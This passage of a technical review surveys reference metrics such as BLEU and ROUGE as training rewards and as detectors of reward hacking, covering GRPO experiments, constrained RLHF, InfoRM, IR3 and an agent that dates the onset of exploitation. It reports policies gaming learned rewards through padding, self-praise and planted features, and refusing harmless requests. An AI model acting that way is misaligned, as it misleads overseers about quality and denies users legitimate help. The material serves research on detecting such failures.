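| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

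Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, so the exact gap between BLEU and the reward models is uncertain. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU with a single Claude reference. Averaging BLEU and reward model scores, after putting both on the same scale, gave better agreement than either score alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can be written in very different ways.

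For training, the researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $R_k$ with the others:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more probable and those with a negative $A_k$ less probable. A constant reward has no effect here, since every answer's reward then equals the mean. Chang and colleagues used random rewards as a control instead.

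They started from 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU. People had written nearly half of the reference answers in this pool, and language models the rest. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on four benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
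| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The reward clearly mattered here, unlike in the German–English experiment. Training with BLEU as the reward improved every model, while random rewards barely helped one and harmed another. But training the models to imitate the same references for the same number of steps worked as well as BLEU on Llama and better on both Qwen models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from good reference answers, and BLEU is one way to learn from them.

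The human evaluation gives some support to the benchmark results. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Those figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so they don't show that people preferred it, and the two annotators agreed only modestly. Still, they give little reason to think that BLEU training ruined the text, as ROUGE training did in 2017. In an automatic fact-checking test, the BLEU-trained model did better than the reward-trained one on two sets of questions and about equally well on a third.

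Training made the answers more likely to start with a stock opening. The smaller BLEU-trained Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the reward-trained version began 70.6% with "Sure!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain "Certainly!", so the word could hardly have raised BLEU much. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a habit that Qwen had picked up in earlier training, which resembles the peakiness effect. The reward therefore doesn't seem to have caused the repeated openings, although they might look like signs of exploitation.

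### Why BLEU does better on instructions than ROUGE does on summaries

On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, ROUGE was no better than choosing the longer text at predicting which summary people preferred. On Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five references did nine points better than choosing the longer answer. The difference between the BLEU and ROUGE formulas doesn't explain these results, because ROUGE-L also did well on Chatbot Arena.

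Better references are part of the explanation. When Chang and colleagues scored the same answers against references from a very weak model instead of a strong one, agreement fell from over 72% to 60.9%, lower than the simple length rule's. The Reddit references were whatever summaries the posters wrote. Replacing XSum's references with better ones had a similar effect.

But strong references are not sufficient. Casola and colleagues found that extra references did not help with summaries by recent models. Reference quality also had less effect in training than in the agreement test. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts, it averaged 42.4 with references from Claude and 41.9 with references from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

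Longer answers should also help, because an overlap score averages over more words. Suppose that each word of the better answer matches the reference with probability 0.45 and each word of the worse one with probability 0.40. If matches are independent, the difference between the two measured match rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55 + 0.40\times0.60}{n}}$$

for answers of $n$ words. At 30 words this is 0.13, and overlap picks the better answer about 65% of the time. At 300 words it is 0.04, and overlap is right about 89% of the time. Real matches come in phrases, so they aren't independent and the actual benefit of length must be smaller.

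BLEU also benefits, less desirably, from favoring longer answers, which users tend to prefer. Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the answers, so BLEU's brevity penalty favored the longer answer in a typical pair. With a 320-token reference, the penalty multiplies the score of a 200-token answer by 0.55 and that of a 240-token answer by 0.72, giving the longer one a 31% advantage before any difference in wording counts. This can't be the whole explanation, since neither the brevity penalty nor n-gram precision achieved high agreement by itself.

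The most important difference may be the size of the quality gap within each pair. Chatbot Arena pairs usually come from two different models, and Chang and colleagues excluded ties, whereas both Reddit summaries in each pair came from the same policy. In the calculation above, widening the gap between the match rates from 0.05 to 0.15 raises accuracy at 30 words to about 88%, nearly as much as making the answers ten times longer. Overlap can also easily detect some failures that matter for instructions. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, answered in both Ukrainian and English, and the better answer shares the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference.

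GRPO, however, compares eight answers from the *same* policy, and ROUGE did badly at that on Reddit. BLEU could still work here because an untrained model's answers vary a great deal. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. BLEU can easily separate such an answer from a relevant one. An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of 1,000 prompts, chosen by the starting model's BLEU score.

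| Training prompts | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 |
| Highest starting BLEU | 33.4 |
| Medium starting BLEU | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Lowest starting BLEU | 45.3 |

BLEU training helped most where the model's answers were furthest from the references, and it did nothing useful where they were already close. Chang and colleagues did not run the same comparison with a reward model, so easy prompts may teach little under any reward. If wide gaps are the reason, BLEU should become less useful as the policy improves and its eight answers to each prompt become more alike. The GRPO runs lasted only 1,250 steps, and the researchers say they did not fully explore training time. Their study shows that a moderate amount of BLEU optimization can be safe, but not how much more would reduce quality.

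One of the paper's runs may show a failure. With Gemini's references, the trained model averaged 34.6, about the same as the starting model. Its score rose from 51.8 to 61.8 on WildBench, but fell from 63.5 to 60.3 on MT-Bench and from 16.2 to 10.1 on the first version of ArenaHard. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training. Against a reference of that length, the brevity penalty multiplies a 300-token answer's score by 0.29 and a 512-token answer's by 0.73. With the same n-gram precision, the longer answer would score two and a half times as high, so the policy has a strong incentive to write up to the limit. The paper reports no answer lengths for this model, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

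### Embedding similarity as a reward

Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore as a reward on the same 1,000 hard prompts. With five references per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.2, the same as with BLEU. A combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L reached 41.6. BERTScore's credit for paraphrases therefore brought no visible advantage. Training on it did not cause an obvious collapse either, though nobody rated the resulting assistants by hand. BERTScore had also changed little when Yan and colleagues used it to train translation models.

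A stronger optimizer might exploit BERTScore by repeating tokens because, unlike BLEU, BERTScore lets any number of output tokens match the same reference token. If an output has two tokens whose best similarities to the reference are 0.9 and 0.7, its precision is 0.80. Repeating the better-matching token raises precision to 0.83. Recall can't fall as long as the other tokens' vectors stay the same, because every reference token still has its old match. In practice the vectors depend on context, so repetition changes them and may remove the benefit. BERTScore recall alone would be a riskier reward than F1 because it doesn't directly penalize extra tokens.

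### METEOR and a ceiling on the reward

A reference metric can affect training without being the reward if researchers use it to decide how far to optimize. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed finding the level at which each reward stops being useful and holding the policy there.

GPT-2, a small language model, was trained with two rewards to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was the METEOR score between the model's line and the line a person had said, which served as the reference. The other was a classifier's judgment of whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Both rewards therefore depended on the reference, and METEOR was part of what the policy optimized.

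To judge the results, the researchers combined six other automatic scores:

$$\text{evaluation} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{SacreBLEU}+\text{ROUGE-2}+\text{BLEU}}{3} + \frac{\text{three diversity scores}}{3}\right)$$

The diversity scores measure how varied the wording is and how long the longest response is. Each of the six scores is rescaled to between 0 and 1 using its range in the training runs. SacreBLEU is a standard implementation of BLEU, so BLEU in effect appears twice.

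Moskovitz and colleagues explain that they designed the score to rise and then fall as the policy optimized METEOR or intent, so that they could study the turning point. They did not design it to represent human preferences, and the study had no human ratings, so the fall is not evidence that the conversations got worse. Rescaling can also make a trivial change look large. In the main comparison of methods, raw BLEU stayed near 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was almost no overlap of longer phrases to lose.

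The researchers located the turning points in three steps:

1. They trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds for each.
2. They recorded both rewards and the evaluation score throughout training.
3. They fitted a tenth-degree polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards, and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data.

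The peak was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. It differed from the peaks found for each reward separately because the two rewards are correlated. A surface of this kind can have 66 coefficients, and the data came from ten training runs, so the peak's exact position may not be reliable.

The most successful method then kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring both rewards to reach these values:

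$$\max_\pi\; -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_{\text{METEOR}} = 0.23,\;\; v_{\text{intent}} = 0.48$$

Here $v$ is the policy's average reward. The algorithm turns each condition into an adjustable weight $\xi_i$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\xi}\; -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the target. If METEOR is below 0.23, its weight grows and training pushes METEOR up. If METEOR is above the target, the weight shrinks and can become negative, in which case training pushes METEOR back down. Ordinary training with fixed weights has no such brake.

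This method got higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the final scores worse. But the researchers chose the targets to maximize the same score they used to compare the methods. They gave PPO an equal number of tuning runs, so the comparison is fair by that score. The results show that the method can hold a policy near a chosen reward level, but they don't show whether this gives better conversations.

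A faster variant used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which searches for a maximum by trial and error. The algorithm keeps three pairs of targets, trains the policy to reach each pair, and measures the evaluation score. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats. This needs only one long training run, but it relies even more on the evaluation score, which now guides every change of target. BLEU and ROUGE-2 are therefore not independent checks on such a run, even though neither appears in the reward.

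The method would be more convincing if human evaluations replaced the doubtful score, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest occasionally pausing training to collect them. The rest of the method would stay the same, so an objection from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* would still apply. They argue that limits on reward or KL distance keep the policy close to its starting point without distinguishing outputs the reward model can score reliably from those it can't. The limits might therefore stop a policy well before it finds the best text that the reward model can score reliably.

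### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimization

Many teams do something simpler: they save checkpoints of the policy at intervals and keep the one that scores highest on a chosen metric. This is a much milder form of best-of-N selection, applied to policies instead of outputs. If a team picks one of 20 checkpoints, the KL distance from a randomly chosen checkpoint is at most $\log 20$, about 3 nats, for the entire test set, by the same reasoning as for MBR decoding. Choosing the best of 20 outputs separately for each of 1,000 prompts gives about 2 nats per prompt by the standard formula, or roughly 2,000 in total.

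When ROUGE is used to choose a checkpoint, the winning score is too high on average. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their ROUGE scores differ only by random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest score will be about 0.37 points above the average, not far below the half-point improvements that summarization papers typically report. The effect is smaller in practice because neighboring checkpoints tend to have similar errors. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes the part of this excess that comes from the particular test examples.

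A metric's preference for a certain style is the more serious problem, and new prompts don't remove it. If Paulus and colleagues had kept the model with the highest ROUGE-L, they would have chosen the least readable of their three models. With OpenAI's summarizers at temperature 0, choosing by ROUGE would have led to the opposite mistake of rejecting an improved policy.

Selection may also have contributed to the constant-reward result in translation. Choshen and colleagues ended each run when BLEU on a development set had not risen for ten evaluations in a row. BLEU therefore helped determine when the random changes stopped, even when the reward was always 1. They attribute the gain to peakiness, but their experiment can't show how much of it came from stopping at a favorable moment.

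The problem extends to choosing the evaluation itself. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of testing reward models for mathematics, where they could check whether an answer was correct. For each of 14 reward models, they measured over-optimization by the gap between two curves as best-of-N selection grew stronger. With $g$ for the score from the reward model under test and $f$ for the true score, the measure is

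$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,dd}{\int_0^k f(d)\,dd}$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance and $k$ its largest value. A $\gamma$ of zero means that the two curves coincide.

Tests that predicted $\gamma$ better were generally also better at predicting how well a policy would perform after training. However, one test had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with performance after PPO, while another that predicted $\gamma$ less well had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with performance. With only 14 reward models, part of that difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues recommend using the degree of over-optimization as a guide when designing tests, not as the goal.

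A team that uses ROUGE to decide when to stop training can still keep a separate check, but if the stopping rule uses ROUGE-L, a related metric such as ROUGE-1 is a poor choice. A small set of human ratings that the team doesn't look at until it has chosen the final checkpoint would have revealed the 2017 summarizer's loss of readability, which ROUGE-1 did not show.

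## Detectors that need no reference text

Human ratings held back until the end of training can expose a bad result, but too late to stop the run. Reference metrics give earlier warnings but require stored answers, which many tasks lack. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of exploitation in models' probabilities and internal vectors, and in training logs.

### KL distance

The cheapest sign to monitor is KL distance, which a run with a KL penalty has to compute anyway. It measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the move was good. The formula for the best policy under the penalized objective makes this explicit. That policy gives each output the probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, so its KL distance for a prompt is

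$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \log Z(x)$$

This formula includes the learned reward but not true quality. If the starting model has four equally likely answers to a prompt and the policy always gives the same one, the distance is $\log 4$, about 1.4 nats, whether that answer is the best or the worst of the four.

Harmless changes can also increase the KL divergence from the starting model more than harmful ones. Suppose the policy begins every answer with a polite phrase that the starting model used 1% of the time. If nothing else changes, this adds $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. If the policy instead always writes "May" where the starting model wrote "May" 20% of the time and the correct month otherwise, this adds $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats.

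A very low KL distance is more informative. Pinsker's inequality implies that at a distance of $D$ nats, the share of outputs of any given type can have changed by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.02 nats, the limit is ten percentage points. At 2 nats it is 100 points, which rules nothing out. OpenAI's good Reddit policies were even further from their starting points, at 14 and 18 nats.

In a recent experiment, the policy with the larger KL distance also performed better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method in which the reward model also reads the policy's internal vectors and keeps learning as the policy trains. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, R2M produced larger KL distances than the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a fixed reward model. It also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following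 (38.2% against 30.2%), although its answers were shorter. A rule that stops training at a set KL distance would have stopped the R2M run first.

### InfoRM: distance from the starting model's answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in a space that is supposed to contain only what matters to people's preferences. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses the prompt and answer into a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers, with some random noise, and then computes the reward from $s$. Training minimizes

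$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting which answer people chose. The second penalizes information about the answer in the vector, so the model should keep only what helps it predict the choice. This design is called an information bottleneck.

The alarm compares the policy's vectors with those of the starting model's answers, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

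$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

which measures each direction in units of its normal variation. If the starting model's answers have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 10 in the first direction counts as a distance of 1, while a shift of 5 in the second counts as 5. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance would rank these two shifts the other way round.

If the vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Miao and colleagues flag an answer as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would be expected to lie that far out. They use the share of flagged answers, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), to detect when a model is exploiting its reward.

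Miao and colleagues tested this by training four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and examining their answers on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as exploiting the reward if it was badly repetitive, refused a harmless request or went off topic. In the plots, only the labelled answers from the policy lie far from the starting model's answers. MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward model. Late in those runs, GPT-4 also judged the policy's answers less favourably. When MOP was used to decide when to stop a Llama-2 run, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one from full training or one trained with a KL penalty.

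These results suggest that the alarm works for fairly blatant failures. The main experiments show the separation in plots, without rates of missed cases or false alarms, and rely on GPT-4 both to label exploitation and to judge quality. In a summarization experiment on OpenAI's Reddit data, GPT-4 also preferred summaries from policies trained with InfoRM to those from policies trained with rival reward models, which supports InfoRM as a reward model but doesn't test the alarm.

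InfoRM replaces the reference text with a reference *distribution*, which has a similar weakness because a good answer of a new kind is also an outlier. For example, if the policy learns to ask which country's law a question is about, and the starting model never did that, the new answers might lie far outside the usual range because they are better. Miao and colleagues found that normal answers stayed within the range, but their reinforcement learning made only one pass over the prompts. A longer run that changes the policy's behavior more could give a different result.

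Many small shifts can also add up. With 128 independent directions, $D^2$ averages 128 for the starting model's answers, and the 1% threshold is about 168. If every direction shifts by 0.56 standard deviations, the average rises to 168 and the test flags about half of the answers, even though no single shift is unusual. The researchers transform the vectors further before the test, so their numbers will differ. They also discard unusual answers from the starting model before estimating its normal range, which could push the false alarm rate above 1%.

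The detector can also miss exploitation. If the starting model already pads its answers, padding won't stand out as an outlier. The detector may also miss an exploit that fooled the people who made the comparisons, because the bottleneck keeps whatever predicts their choices, including their mistakes. In the experiments, InfoRM learned from the same human comparisons as the ordinary reward models it monitored, so it may share some of their errors. A team also has to train an InfoRM model before using the detector, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

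Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma\,D(x,y)\big]$$

GPT-4 judged that the penalty improved the policies. On one set of harmful prompts, the penalized Llama-2 policy won 39% of comparisons with the unpenalized one and lost 16%. MOP stayed low in these runs, but it is no longer independent evidence, because training was reducing the distance used to compute it.

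### Similarity among exploiting answers

Huang and colleagues looked for exploitation in the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors a language model computes as it processes text. In one example, a reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

For each of 100 prompts, researchers sorted the policy's answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward and eight that didn't. They averaged each answer's last-layer hidden states over its tokens and computed the cosine similarity between answers, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

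This suggests that a detector could compare new answers with known examples of both kinds. However, these are averages, and how many answers such a detector would misjudge depends on how much the groups overlap. The comparisons were also among answers to the same prompt, and across prompts, differences in topic might matter more than exploitation. Huang and colleagues used the result to motivate R2M and did not build or test a detector from it.

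Stored examples would also go out of date. When the researchers processed the same text with the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240, the hidden states differed significantly between checkpoints, so a detector would have to recompute its examples for each one.

### IR3: reconstructing the reward from the policy's behaviour

KL distance is an average over the policy's outputs, so it doesn't show which outputs became more common. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover that information using only outputs from the policy and the starting model, without access to the learned reward.

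They train a network $R$ on sets of five answers to one prompt, one from the policy and four from the starting model. The network has to pick out the policy's answer, and its probability of choosing answer $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The best possible $R$ equals $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ plus a constant for each prompt. For example, if one answer is ten times as common under the policy $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$, and the other four are equally common under both, the first answer should get a probability of 10/14, or 71%. This log ratio also equals the learned reward divided by $\beta$, again up to a constant, by the formula for the best penalized policy. $R$ can therefore stand in for the reward that shaped the policy. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

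The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to split $R$ into a sum of feature contributions. The researchers then collect examples of known exploitation and compare each feature's average contribution in those examples with its usual one. They flag features that raise the reward and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a policy that exploited a preference for length, they found 22 such features, including wordy elaboration, restatement and unnecessary caveats. The detector's score is the total contribution of the flagged features.

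Beigi and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen exploiting answer a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Type of exploitation | Learned reward | Simple rule for that type | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with a known true reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
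| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The simple rule was useful only for length, where measuring the answer's length achieved most of IR3's performance. IR3's AUROC of 0.88 is good, but when exploitation is rare, most of the answers it flags can be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 answers exploit the reward and the team accepts false alarms on 5% of normal answers, IR3 would catch about 10 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 others. The length rule would catch about 6 with the same number of false alarms. These estimates assume that the scores of exploiting and normal answers are both bell-shaped with equal spread.

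Further training with a penalty on the flagged features gives better evidence that they matter. With the penalty, the true reward in the simulated setting rose from 3.52 to 4.38. In the caution setting, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the policy still refused about nine in ten harmful ones.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge IR3's two main limitations. It works only after training, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploitation it is supposed to find, so it may miss a kind that nobody has noticed yet. A reference metric doesn't need such examples, although it may miss the new exploit for other reasons.

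### Finding the step at which exploitation begins

None of these tests checks an alarm's timing against a known start of reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs in which the start is known. In rubric-based training, the reward comes from a language model that grades each answer against written criteria. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer: certain words, a particular format, or phrases of blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

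They defined the onset as the first step at which two smoothed signals both exceed their thresholds. The first signal is the average gap between the full reward and the ordinary grade, and the second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most frequent result as the onset and reported the full range.

Under this definition, the gap is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature, because the ordinary grade cancels out. Both signals therefore measure how common the feature has become rather than how much harm it does. The onset is when the feature spreads, and quality may start to fall at a different time.

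Wang and colleagues then built a language-model agent to find when the exploitation began, using training logs that contain prompts, answers, total scores and grading criteria. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step where it took hold. A simpler monitor examines the text one step at a time.

| Run | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Step-by-step monitor |
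|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

The agent's average error was 20 steps, and most of that error came from the format run, where the onset itself is uncertain. Comparing steps seems essential, since a single self-praising answer may just look odd, while a steady increase in self-praise is easy to recognize. But the planted features were also easy to name and count, and each run had only one. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

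Features that occurred more often in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. In the instruction runs, the odds of finding the planted words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and that exploit began at step 116. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, and the exploit began at step 478. If this pattern holds more widely, the earliest exploits will often be the ones that look most like good writing.

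A second language-model judge might have missed the damage. The model that had learned self-praise from the instruction data scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher (10.5 against 8.5).

ROUGE might also have missed the self-praise. As with the padded Reddit summaries, a few chance matches among the added words can keep F1 from falling.

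### The missing comparison with reference metrics

None of these four papers includes ROUGE, BLEU or BERTScore among its baselines, so their results can't show whether the newer detectors are better than reference metrics at identifying reward exploitation.

Comparing reference metrics with the newer detectors would have been easy for summarization. The InfoRM and R2M papers both include experiments on Reddit posts, which come with reference summaries. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries with those references, so they already had all the text that ROUGE needs. Researchers could ask people to label a few hundred of the summaries as exploiting or normal, then compute an AUROC for ROUGE, BERTScore and each newer detector on the same labels.

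The newer detectors would not necessarily outperform reference metrics. GPT-4's criteria in the InfoRM study were repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance, which usually reduce overlap with a helpful reference. For example, an eight-word refusal that shares three words with a 60-word reference has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.09. However, when a prompt asks for something harmful, the reference may be a refusal, so a policy that refuses everything could score well.

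Cost and access favour reference metrics, as this comparison shows.

| Method | What it needs besides the policy's outputs |
|---|---|
| ROUGE, BLEU | Reference texts |
| BERTScore | Reference texts and a general-purpose language model |
| KL distance | Output probabilities from the policy and the starting model |
| InfoRM's alarm | A specially trained reward model and outputs from the starting model |
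| Hidden-state similarity | The policy's internal vectors and sorted examples |
| IR3 | Outputs from the starting model, two newly trained networks and examples of exploitation |
| Wang and colleagues' agent | Scores from the training log and a capable language model |

An ordinary computer can calculate ROUGE for thousands of summaries in minutes. An outside evaluator can use it on a model available only through a website, where hidden states are inaccessible. ROUGE also doesn't depend on the reward model or the comparisons used to train it. The references may be flawed, but there is no particular reason why exploiting the reward model would bring a policy's summaries closer to them.

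Reference metrics are also convenient for checking old checkpoints. If a team discovers a new exploit months after training, it can score all its saved outputs with the same references and formula. InfoRM can score saved outputs too, but retraining its reward model changes the space in which it measures distance, so the team would have to recalculate every earlier value. To recover hidden states, the team would need the weights of each old checkpoint, which take up far more storage than a few thousand summaries.

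## Telling exploitation from improvement when the scores part

Teams that monitor training with a reference metric often see the learned reward rise while ROUGE or BLEU falls. The more often the same fall accompanies real improvement, the weaker it is as evidence of exploitation.

### The weight of a fall in the score

Let $E$ mean that the policy has become worse by exploiting its reward, $I$ that it has improved, and $D$ that the scores have diverged. By Bayes' rule,

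$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(I\mid D)} \;=\; \frac{P(E)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid I)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds of exploitation. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are those a team would have given before looking at the reference metric, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the new evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

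In this hypothetical example, one checkpoint in five is exploiting its reward, so the prior odds of exploitation are 1 to 4. All the percentages are invented.

| Change in ROUGE-L | Exploiting checkpoints | Improved checkpoints | Likelihood ratio | Probability of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Moderate fall | 60% | 49.5% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Fall to near zero | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 91% |

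A moderate fall barely changes the probability, even though most exploiting checkpoints show one, because about half of the improved checkpoints show one too.

Fernandes and colleagues' translation study gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio from real data. BLEU fell in all 5 comparisons where people rated the optimized translations lower, and in 6 of the 11 where people rated them higher, so the ratio is $(5/5)/(6/11)$, or about 1.8. With prior odds of 1 to 4, a fall in BLEU would raise the probability of exploitation from 20% to 31%. Sixteen comparisons on four datasets are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but it is clearly far below 40.

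In the BLEURT fine-tuning study, Shu and colleagues judged 5 of their 40 diverging translations to be worse (12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 26%).

This figure is a posterior probability, so it already includes the prior odds for those models, which the researchers had fine-tuned for only one or two passes over the data. It doesn't apply to a late, over-optimized checkpoint. Five of the 40 translations were worse, which gives odds of 1 to 7. If the prior odds of exploitation were 20 times as high, the same evidence would give odds of 20 to 7, or 74%. The likelihood ratio would probably change too, since the falls in BLEU get larger as a run collapses. In the run that produced the hotel passage, nearly every such disagreement would have involved a useless translation.

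The prior probability of exploitation should therefore rise as training goes on, but it is hard to say by how much. In the runs where Wang and colleagues planted a flaw in the reward, the onset of exploitation varied by hundreds of steps. After that, the ordinary grade, which excludes the planted bonus, sometimes fell and sometimes only levelled off.

### PACE: predicting the gain before optimizing

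A team can also estimate in advance how much quality a learned reward should buy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, introduced a method for this called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion). It starts from a fixed set of texts with learned rewards $r$ and human ratings $J$, and gives each text a weight proportional to $e^{tr}$. Raising $t$ shifts weight toward high-reward texts, just as lowering the KL penalty does for the best penalized policy. If $d$ is the KL distance between the weighted and unweighted sets, the average human rating changes by approximately

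$$\Delta(d) = A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

With $Z$ for the learned reward rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\bar J$ for the human rating minus its average, the coefficients are

$$A = \sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[\bar J Z^2] - \tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

$A$ measures how closely human ratings follow the learned reward overall, and determines the initial gain. $B$ measures how the curve bends. Its main term is negative when texts with extreme rewards, high or low, are worse than average. The other term corrects for a lopsided distribution of rewards, which changes how much KL distance a given shift in weight produces.

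The curve has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-N. They defined $d$ as the square root of the KL distance. If $d$ is instead the KL distance itself, their curve is $\alpha\sqrt d - \beta d$. They fitted it to results collected after optimizing, whereas PACE needs only ratings collected beforehand.

Correlation determines $A$ (for a given spread of human ratings) but not $B$, so two rewards with equal correlation can have different gain curves. Suppose that each of two rewards sorts the same texts into three equal groups, and that these are the average human ratings in each group:

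| | Lowest reward | Middle | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
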